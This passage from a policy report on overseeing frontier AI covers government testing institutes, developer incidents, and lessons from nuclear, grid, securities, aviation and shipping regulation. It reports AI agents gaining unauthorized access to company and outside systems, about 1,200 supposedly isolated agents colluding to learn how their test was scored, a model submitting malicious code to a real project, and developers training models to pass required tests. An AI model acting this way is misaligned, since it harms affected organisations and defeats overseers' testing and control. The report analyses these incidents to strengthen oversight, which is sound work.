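OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, and the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports later deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can decline to renew its agreement.

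AISI's access to models before release proved fragile in 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). OpenAI had given AISI its GPT-6 Astra model for testing the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

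Later that month, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Kelly described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). By 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

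AISI's access therefore depended first on a company and then on a foreign government. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not overrule an American export ban, so Britain would also need an agreement with the US government.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The July attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, grew out of problems that the company's staff had partly seen in May. Engineers noticed unauthorized traffic from AI agents in OpenAI's internal systems that month but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite a UN scientific panel's brief on the incident.

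No outsider could have spotted the traffic in May, because only OpenAI could see it. This supports the view that developers have to do most of the monitoring. But OpenAI's engineers had the evidence and missed what it meant, so access and technical skill weren't enough. A company also needs people whose job is to follow up on odd results and who have time to do it.

OpenAI's disclosure of its incident gave Anthropic a reason to search about 141,000 existing records of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. This is a strong argument for making developers share incident reports quickly with one another as well as with the state.

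METR investigated the OpenAI incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. METR, a small non-profit, made sense of a very complicated failure within weeks, but it needed records that only OpenAI could supply, and it got involved after the damage. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the May traffic when it happened, an outside investigator with a legal right to those records could have asked about it that month.

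### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had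 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while doing useful safety work. On either account, OpenAI decides what its staff may tell the people checking its models, and employees who misjudge the limits can lose their jobs. California's law protects employees who take their concerns to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to a private evaluator like METR. A legislature could extend the protection to employees who speak to state-approved evaluators, and require those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

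### AISI's own accident

Public testers make serious mistakes too. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm. It later acknowledged that it should not have given the model unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, according to Eastern Eye.

AISI halted some of its testing, suspended further work with Mythos and tightened its controls. It reported itself to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and data protection regulator, and in October it published an investigation into why the model had behaved as it did. AISI responded well, but its original error was basic for an institute that exists to understand dangerous models. Any law on containing models during tests should therefore apply to government testers and private evaluators as well as to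 developers.

Parliament should also be able to question AISI about such mistakes. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

### Government testers or private assessors

A government could do the essential testing itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. If AISI spent its whole regular budget on five developers, it would have about $18 million a year for each. The illustrative 1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would pay for 11 institutes of AISI's size.

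The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the American government already has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. It lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and enough people who know how to use those methods. Congress could require developers to provide access and could pay for more staff. Private assessors would need most of the same things. Several competing firms would each have to build them from scratch, and they would hire from the same small group of experts.

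Private assessors have advantages too. They can pay more, they may invent better tests, and the White House can't dismiss their directors. They could also supply tools to a public tester. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions intended to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks and the first such test from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, so a supplier of test questions may have a financial link to a company whose models those questions will measure.

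Government testers should probably lead on the most dangerous abilities, while at least one independent evaluator repeats some of their work and publishes its own conclusions. This would cost more than using one tester, but CAISI's trouble publishing and AISI's suspension of its Mythos tests show how easily a single institution can stop producing information. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could accredit and fund the second evaluator, so that the developer would neither choose it nor control its pay. If the number of companies needing tests grew from five to 50, a larger private industry would make more sense.

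### How standards bodies work

Standards let different testers measure the same thing in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, which nominate experts to a committee. The committee drafts a text, collects comments and revises it. At least two-thirds of the participating countries must then vote for the draft. The process usually takes about three years.

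ISO and the IEC published their main standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires organisations to have a process for assessing and handling risks. It doesn't specify how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or how much risk to accept, so a company could meet the standard and still release a very risky model.

Most experts on standards committees are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. Large companies can spare an engineer for years of meetings, but few charities can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of Europe's main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because companies employ most of the people who understand the systems, but it is a good reason to pay independent experts to attend.

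In Europe, late standards can delay the law. The EU's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk uses of AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. The missing standards are a large part of the reason the digital omnibus would delay the rules for high-risk uses.

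The Commission avoided this problem for frontier models by having independent experts write the code of practice. They took about ten months and received comments from roughly 1,000 participants. The code is less detailed than a full standard, but it shows that a small group with a firm deadline can work much faster than a committee that needs consensus among many countries.

NIST staff write guidance, invite public comments and revise the text. Their draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could otherwise do, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The final version will be voluntary. Binding rules take longer, since an American agency normally has to consult the public and justify each change. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition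 of a reportable incident. The institute also defends public consultation, which makes it harder for companies to shape rules in private.

More staff and shorter deadlines would remove only some of the delay, because the science is unsettled too. Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, says in Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026) that an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it" at the same time. Drug regulators could rely on randomized trials, but nobody has an equally trusted method for testing whether a model might escape human control.

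Like Hassabis, Tabassi expects developers to train their models to pass any required test. A developer can also run a published test privately and submit the model only when it expects a good result. Regulators will therefore need to replace their tests often and keep some of them secret. The ordinary process for writing standards makes this difficult.

### Measuring danger and setting the limit

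Tabassi also worries that when a tester announces that a model has passed, the public will think the model is safe. Passing means only that the result met a threshold that someone chose.

Suppose a careful study finds that 10% of beginners can complete a hazardous laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15% can do it with a new model's help. Scientists should decide how many people the study needed, whether the task resembles real weapons work and how far to trust the result. Their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether five more successes per 100 beginners is too many, given how the model could help hospitals. That decision is a value judgment, and the right to make it depends on political authority.

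Experts still influence the judgment by how they report their results. If the true increase could plausibly be anything from one to nine percentage points, a tester who reports only the middle figure hides a possibility that a cautious official would want to know about. Testers should publish the whole range and list the dangers they couldn't measure. Scientists can also estimate how many extra attacks a given increase might cause, which helps officials choose a limit without making the choice for them.

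Standards bodies could make the same separation. A standard for testing biological risk could specify the tasks, the number of participants and the access testers need, but let a public authority set the maximum acceptable result. The authority could then tighten the limit after an incident without waiting three years for a committee to revise the test.

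## When industries policed themselves: nuclear power, electricity and securities

The government lacks enough expert inspectors for AI, as it did for nuclear power in 1979, when American nuclear utilities set up their own inspection body. Electricity companies and stockbrokers also have private bodies that write rules and check whether members follow them. The records of these bodies help show whether an AI industry body could protect the public, and how much government support it would need.

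### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the utilities' motives in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Officials told him that before the accident each utility had acted independently of the others. Afterwards the utilities realized that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them.

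The federal commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected nuclear sites at the time. Every two years, a team of about 20 inspected each site. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant watching how people ran it, including in simulated emergencies.

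INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The utilities' jointly owned insurer also charged plants with good INPO grades less to cover damage on site. It would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO, so utilities had little practical choice about membership, even though the law did not require it.

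### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO used its influence most famously at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent letters detailing its concerns, but the plant kept running. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, and a panel INPO had convened criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

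Public agencies rarely manage to force out a company's leadership, so this was an impressive use of peer pressure. But the shutdown came more than two years after INPO's first warnings, and a public regulator had to order it. Rees compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet. INPO could rely on persuasion because utilities knew the NRC might step in if persuasion failed.

People living near Peach Bottom couldn't read INPO's warnings. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant, but it keeps its assessments from the public. A campaign group sued the NRC to release INPO reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them secret. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it leaves the public unable to judge how good the inspections are.

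### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have become much safer since 1979. The Oil Spill Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

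But the NRC also tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and stationed inspectors at every plant. INPO and the new federal rules reached all the reactors at about the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with. Commercial pressure also helped. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. INPO probably deserves the most credit for work that the NRC doesn't do, such as grading plants against one another and arranging for good operators to help weak ones.

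INPO and the NRC have also missed serious dangers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. A lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure. INPO's inspections had not caught the corrosion, and the NRC had let the owner delay shutting down the reactor for an inspection.

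INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026, according to Camacho. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said INPO had not had much contact with some reactor vendors, many of which make very small reactors (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)). Insurers may eventually push these companies to join.

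The NRC plans to do fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If Rees is right, cutting inspections is a risky way to save money, because weakening the NRC would also weaken INPO.

### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

Utilities created the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the Northeast. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbors within minutes. NERC wrote rules to prevent this, but companies could ignore them without penalty.

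On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility that also owned Davis-Besse, sagged into overgrown trees while its control-room alarm software was not working. The failure spread until about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power, some for up to four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) gives estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

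Investigators found at least seven violations of NERC's rules, according to The Washington Times (2004). They thought cutting off 200 megawatts of demand an hour earlier might have contained the failure. That is about 0.3% of the demand that eventually lost power. The causes were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. NERC already had much of the necessary knowledge but couldn't make FirstEnergy act on it.

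The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the rules binding, and Congress did so in 2005. NERC still develops the standards, and industry representatives vote on them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each one. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

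Even with these powers, NERC could be slow to adopt strict rules. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection against freezing. The industry dropped a proposal for a binding standard and issued voluntary guidance instead. Ten years later Winter Storm Uri cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. NERC's first binding rules for cold weather took effect in 2023.

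FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular danger, but Thomas points out that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. His plan for an AI body would close that gap.

The grid did better in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern brought days of extreme cold. Ice on local lines left about a million people without power, but operators never had to cut power deliberately to protect the wider grid. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026) gives much of the credit to winter preparations since Uri. Robb, who runs NERC, acknowledges that the storm was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand.

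Other results are mixed. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. But power plants have become less dependable. According to Utility Dive, their rate of unplanned outages reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% before. Many of the coal plants are more than 40 years old, and NERC cannot make anyone build new ones.

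### How power over stockbrokers moved to the SEC

In the 1930s Congress left most of the policing of securities markets to stock exchanges and an association of brokers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute article on AI regulation, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' decisions and change their rules.

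The brokers' association's failure to police its market in the 1990s showed why the SEC needed this power. The association ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. Two finance professors noticed that dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers. The association then separated its regulatory work from the market, and in 2007 that work became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

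It is hard to call FINRA a success or a failure. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. The researchers could count them because FINRA, unlike INPO, publishes disciplinary records. A government agency might not have done better. FINRA and the SEC, which is a government agency, had both examined Bernard Madoff's firm, and neither discovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

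The SEC has also tried relying on firms without a strong private body to oversee them. In 2004 it started a voluntary program that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### The Alpine case

Expulsion from FINRA can put a firm out of business. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, had misused customers' money, and ordered the firm expelled. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of violating an interim order and began a faster procedure to expel it, and Alpine sued.

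In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling rested on the well-established principle that Congress may let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final authority.

The Cato article argues that this limit undermines the case for a FINRA for AI. A loosely supervised private body could use government power without answering to the public, while tight supervision would bring back the delays it was meant to avoid. The article therefore proposes leaving testing and audits to private organizations, but letting them impose penalties or ban releases only if a federal agency has promptly reviewed those decisions. Otherwise, only the agency could take those actions.

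That division seems right, and it need not be slow. If a private inspector found that a model was escaping its test environment, a public official could order an immediate temporary halt, so the inspector would not need that power. The developer could then ask a court for a quick review.

The article also proposes creating several private bodies, each handling one kind of risk under a different agency, but this is less convincing. A body for biological risks, for example, would answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. This would make good use of each agency's knowledge, but the bodies would compete for the same few experts, as rival private assessors would.

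### Offshore drilling's attempt to copy INPO

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Oil Spill Commission called for stronger federal oversight and urged oil companies to also create a safety institute like the nuclear industry's INPO.

The commission insisted that the institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and also lobbied for it. Industry representatives told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. Federal regulators had copied many of these standards into law.

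The American Petroleum Institute created the new body anyway, as the Center for Offshore Safety. In a 2016 report, the National Academies called for an independent organization with no advocacy role (Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016)). The center's director replied that it already ran several of the recommended programs and said, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016)).

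Many companies never joined. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) puts members' share of offshore operations at just over 60%. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, checked the center's figures against federal data and found that the center had counted only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024. The nine uncounted deaths include five in 2022 at facilities run by nonmembers.

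The center has still been useful. According to the blog, it has strengthened companies' safety management and spread good practice, and the National Academies found that the industry as a whole had improved since 2010. But the government also made safety management systems compulsory and created an agency devoted to offshore safety, so the improvement wasn't all due to the center.

Public regulation probably matters a great deal to safety in the offshore oil industry. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The Oil Spill Commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation.

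### Where AI developers differ

Four conditions help explain these results: whether one member's accident threatens the rest, whether a public regulator can step in, whether inspectors can compare members, and whether members have few secrets from one another.

| | One accident hurts all | Public regulator can step in | Members are easy to compare | Members have few secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
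| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity grid | Yes | Since 2005 | Mostly | Mostly |
| Securities | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Offshore drilling | Partly | Yes, but weakly before 2010 | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly | In the EU, but no US licensing law | Partly | No |

AI developers share some risk. A disaster at one company could lead governments to restrict them all, much as the 2011 Fukushima accident hastened the end of nuclear power in Germany. But American utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they could help each other run their plants better without losing customers, while an AI developer that helps a rival may lose business to it. An AI company's competitors may also escape the consequences of its scandals, or even gain from them. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

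Nuclear plant owners also gain more financially from safety than AI developers do. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so advice that prevents one is worth a lot to the plant's owner. AI developers have a similar incentive to prevent everyday failures that annoy customers, but a much weaker one to prevent catastrophes that would mostly hurt strangers.

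American developers also lack a regulator like the NRC, since no federal law sets up a regular process for stopping an unsafe model. CAISI is much smaller than even INPO, which had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget in 2010. If developers founded an industry body now, it would resemble NERC before 2003, which had good engineers but no way to make a reluctant member comply.

Congress has tended to grant such powers only after a disaster. *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security* (Michael, 2006) describes how the federal government took over part of airport security after the attacks of September 2001, and put the accounting profession under a new supervised board after the Enron scandal. Waiting for a similar disaster would be a bad plan for AI, which could cause an epidemic.

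Inspectors would find frontier models harder to compare than reactors. American reactors use two basic designs, and INPO can judge operators by familiar measures such as unplanned shutdowns. AI models change every few months, so a visit every two years would miss most of them. Voluntary schemes have done badly when members' operations vary widely. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that chemical plants in the industry's Responsible Care program released about 16% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it.

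But AI developers' working practices are easier to compare than their models. Inspectors could check how well each company isolates models during testing, how quickly staff follow up on strange behavior, and whether safety teams have enough people. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a private meeting of their chief executives, like those INPO holds, could put pressure on the worst performer.

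Secrecy would make it difficult for an AI body to borrow inspectors from its members, as INPO does. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI could learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Brokers have secrets too, so FINRA uses its own full-time examiners. An AI body should do the same and make examiners wait before they take a job with a rival of a developer they have inspected. Membership would also have to be compulsory, as it is for brokers.

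Developers should still share what they learn from near misses. Offshore companies were slow to do this because they feared regulators and lawyers would use the information against them. According to the National Academies, a voluntary reporting program took more than a decade to reach companies responsible for about 90% of offshore production. Airlines have legal protection for much of the safety information they share. Congress could give AI developers similar protection for their reports but leave the underlying records available to courts, so that victims could still prove their case.

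## When safety checks were delegated to private firms: aircraft, ships and pollution audits

In delegated certification, a government lets private parties carry out checks that the law requires but keeps the final decision. Sometimes the private party is the manufacturer whose product needs approval. Governments have used private checkers for aircraft, ships and factory pollution, mainly because they had too few inspectors of their own.

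### How a manufacturer's employees act for the government

No new type of airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, part of the government's online code of regulations, sets out how a manufacturer can get the authority to do some of the FAA's work. In practice the process runs roughly as follows:

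1. The manufacturer applies to perform particular functions. It has to show that it has the staff, facilities and experience, and the FAA must approve its manual of procedures.
2. It sets up a unit of employees who will make safety findings on the FAA's behalf.
3. For each new design, the FAA decides which checks to delegate and which to keep.
4. For a delegated check, someone in the unit examines the evidence from the company's engineers and decides whether the design meets the rule.
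5. The FAA reviews some of the unit's work, makes the findings it kept for itself, and issues the certificate.

The FAA can inspect the unit at any time and end its authority for any reason. The company must protect the unit's members from interference, but it also pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, but it used to rely more on individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) moved much of this work to company units. Boeing then chose its unit's members with little FAA involvement, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the earlier one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did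 not decide as the FAA would.

By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA's system, which Amodei wants to use as a model for regulating AI, is therefore one in which the companies do most of the checking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could activate the software.

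The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those to Boeing too.

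Boeing's designees knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, and a designee agreed that they could describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 another designee asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments, but nobody passed the concern to the FAA.

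Several designees also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The designees did not tell the FAA about the test, because no rule specifically required them to.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people, bringing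 the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

Delegation helps explain why the FAA understood MCAS so poorly before the first crash, but not why the planes were still flying when the second happened. By then the FAA had an alarming estimate and the power to ground them.

### What the inquiries found

The FAA's Boeing office had 42 to 45 employees, including about 24 engineers, to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing designees. That is more than 60 per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. An international panel of regulators found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, and that some of them were new to the work.

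In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the designees who responded perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general, who is independent of both parties, reached similar conclusions about delegation in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. That report found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members' independence.

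The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. A procedural audit might therefore have passed the MAX.

More checking by public officials would not necessarily have made the plane safe, because a public agency with plenty of good engineers can still make bad decisions if its managers want to please the company. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, for example over the 787's protection against lightning. In an FAA survey of its safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the result fits the committee's other evidence.

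### What Congress changed

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The new law barred the FAA from delegating the review of key safety design features (Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*). Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a design unit (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary*, 2020). The law also made it illegal to put undue pressure on unit members or give them conflicting work (Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

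Under *49 U.S.C. § 44736*, the FAA must assign its own experts to stay in regular contact with the unit members who make safety findings. It must also audit each unit at least once every seven years.

The advisers are probably the most useful change, because Boeing's designees had noticed several of the problems with MCAS but that information never left the company. An audit every seven years is much too infrequent to catch problems while a new aircraft is being developed. Under the law, the manufacturer also still pays the people who check its work.

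A legally required expert panel found that the Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA still doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation, according to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing error rather than a design flaw: Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA still didn't have enough information to judge the risks in Boeing's factories (FlightGlobal's *FAA lacks adequate method to oversee Boeing production issues*).

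The FAA can take back work it has delegated, and it has done so with Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025. An AI regulator could similarly withdraw one delegated task from a developer after a mistake, which is a more credible threat than shutting the company down.

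### Why aviation still delegates

The FAA defends delegation by pointing to the safety record of American airlines. Their death rate per passenger fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018, and only one of their passengers died in an accident from 2010 to 2018. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but it involved a military helicopter and crowded airspace rather than a badly certified airliner.

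That record is less relevant than it seems. It covers only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out all 346 people who died on the MAX, a plane the FAA had certified. Better pilot training, warning systems and sharing of safety data also account for much of the fall in deaths.

The size of the job is a better reason to delegate. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. The FAA still prefers to work through companies because it finds managing organizations more efficient than managing many individuals, according to an order described in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025).

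An AI regulator would have less need to delegate than an aviation regulator. A single airliner has thousands of parts and systems that need approval, while there are only about five frontier developers to test.

Delegation also works better for routine checks than for judgments about new technology. A Boeing employee can reliably confirm that a seat withstands a force the rules specify. MCAS was new, and the existing guidance didn't deal well with adding new technology to an old design. Many of the dangerous abilities of frontier models are also new. A government could safely let developers certify routine matters, such as whether they have installed required security controls, but it should judge new dangers itself.

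### Ships and the societies that certify them

Shipping relies on outside organizations called classification societies, rather than the manufacturer's employees, to check ships. The societies began in eighteenth-century London as a service to insurers, who wanted to know which ships were sound, but today shipowners pay them. A society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery and sends surveyors to inspect the ships. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, often also authorizes the society to issue the safety certificates that international treaties require.

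An owner can usually choose among several societies and can switch, so a strict society risks losing business to a lenient one.

On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship. A French court found in 2008 that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate hastily and under commercial pressure. The court convicted RINA, the oil company Total and the ship's owner and manager of causing pollution, and awarded €192 million in damages against them.

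RINA argued on appeal that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted for the Maltese state. France's highest court rejected this argument in 2012, ruling that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case.

Spain had less success after the *Prestige* disaster. In November 2002 a storm damaged the 26-year-old tanker, registered in the Bahamas, off Galicia. Spain refused to let it shelter in port, and tugs pulled it out to sea, where it broke up and sank, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had certified the ship, for about $1 billion in New York. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for the bureau because Spain had not produced enough evidence that the bureau had been reckless. The judges did not decide whether a classification society owes any duty to a country whose coast a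 ship pollutes.

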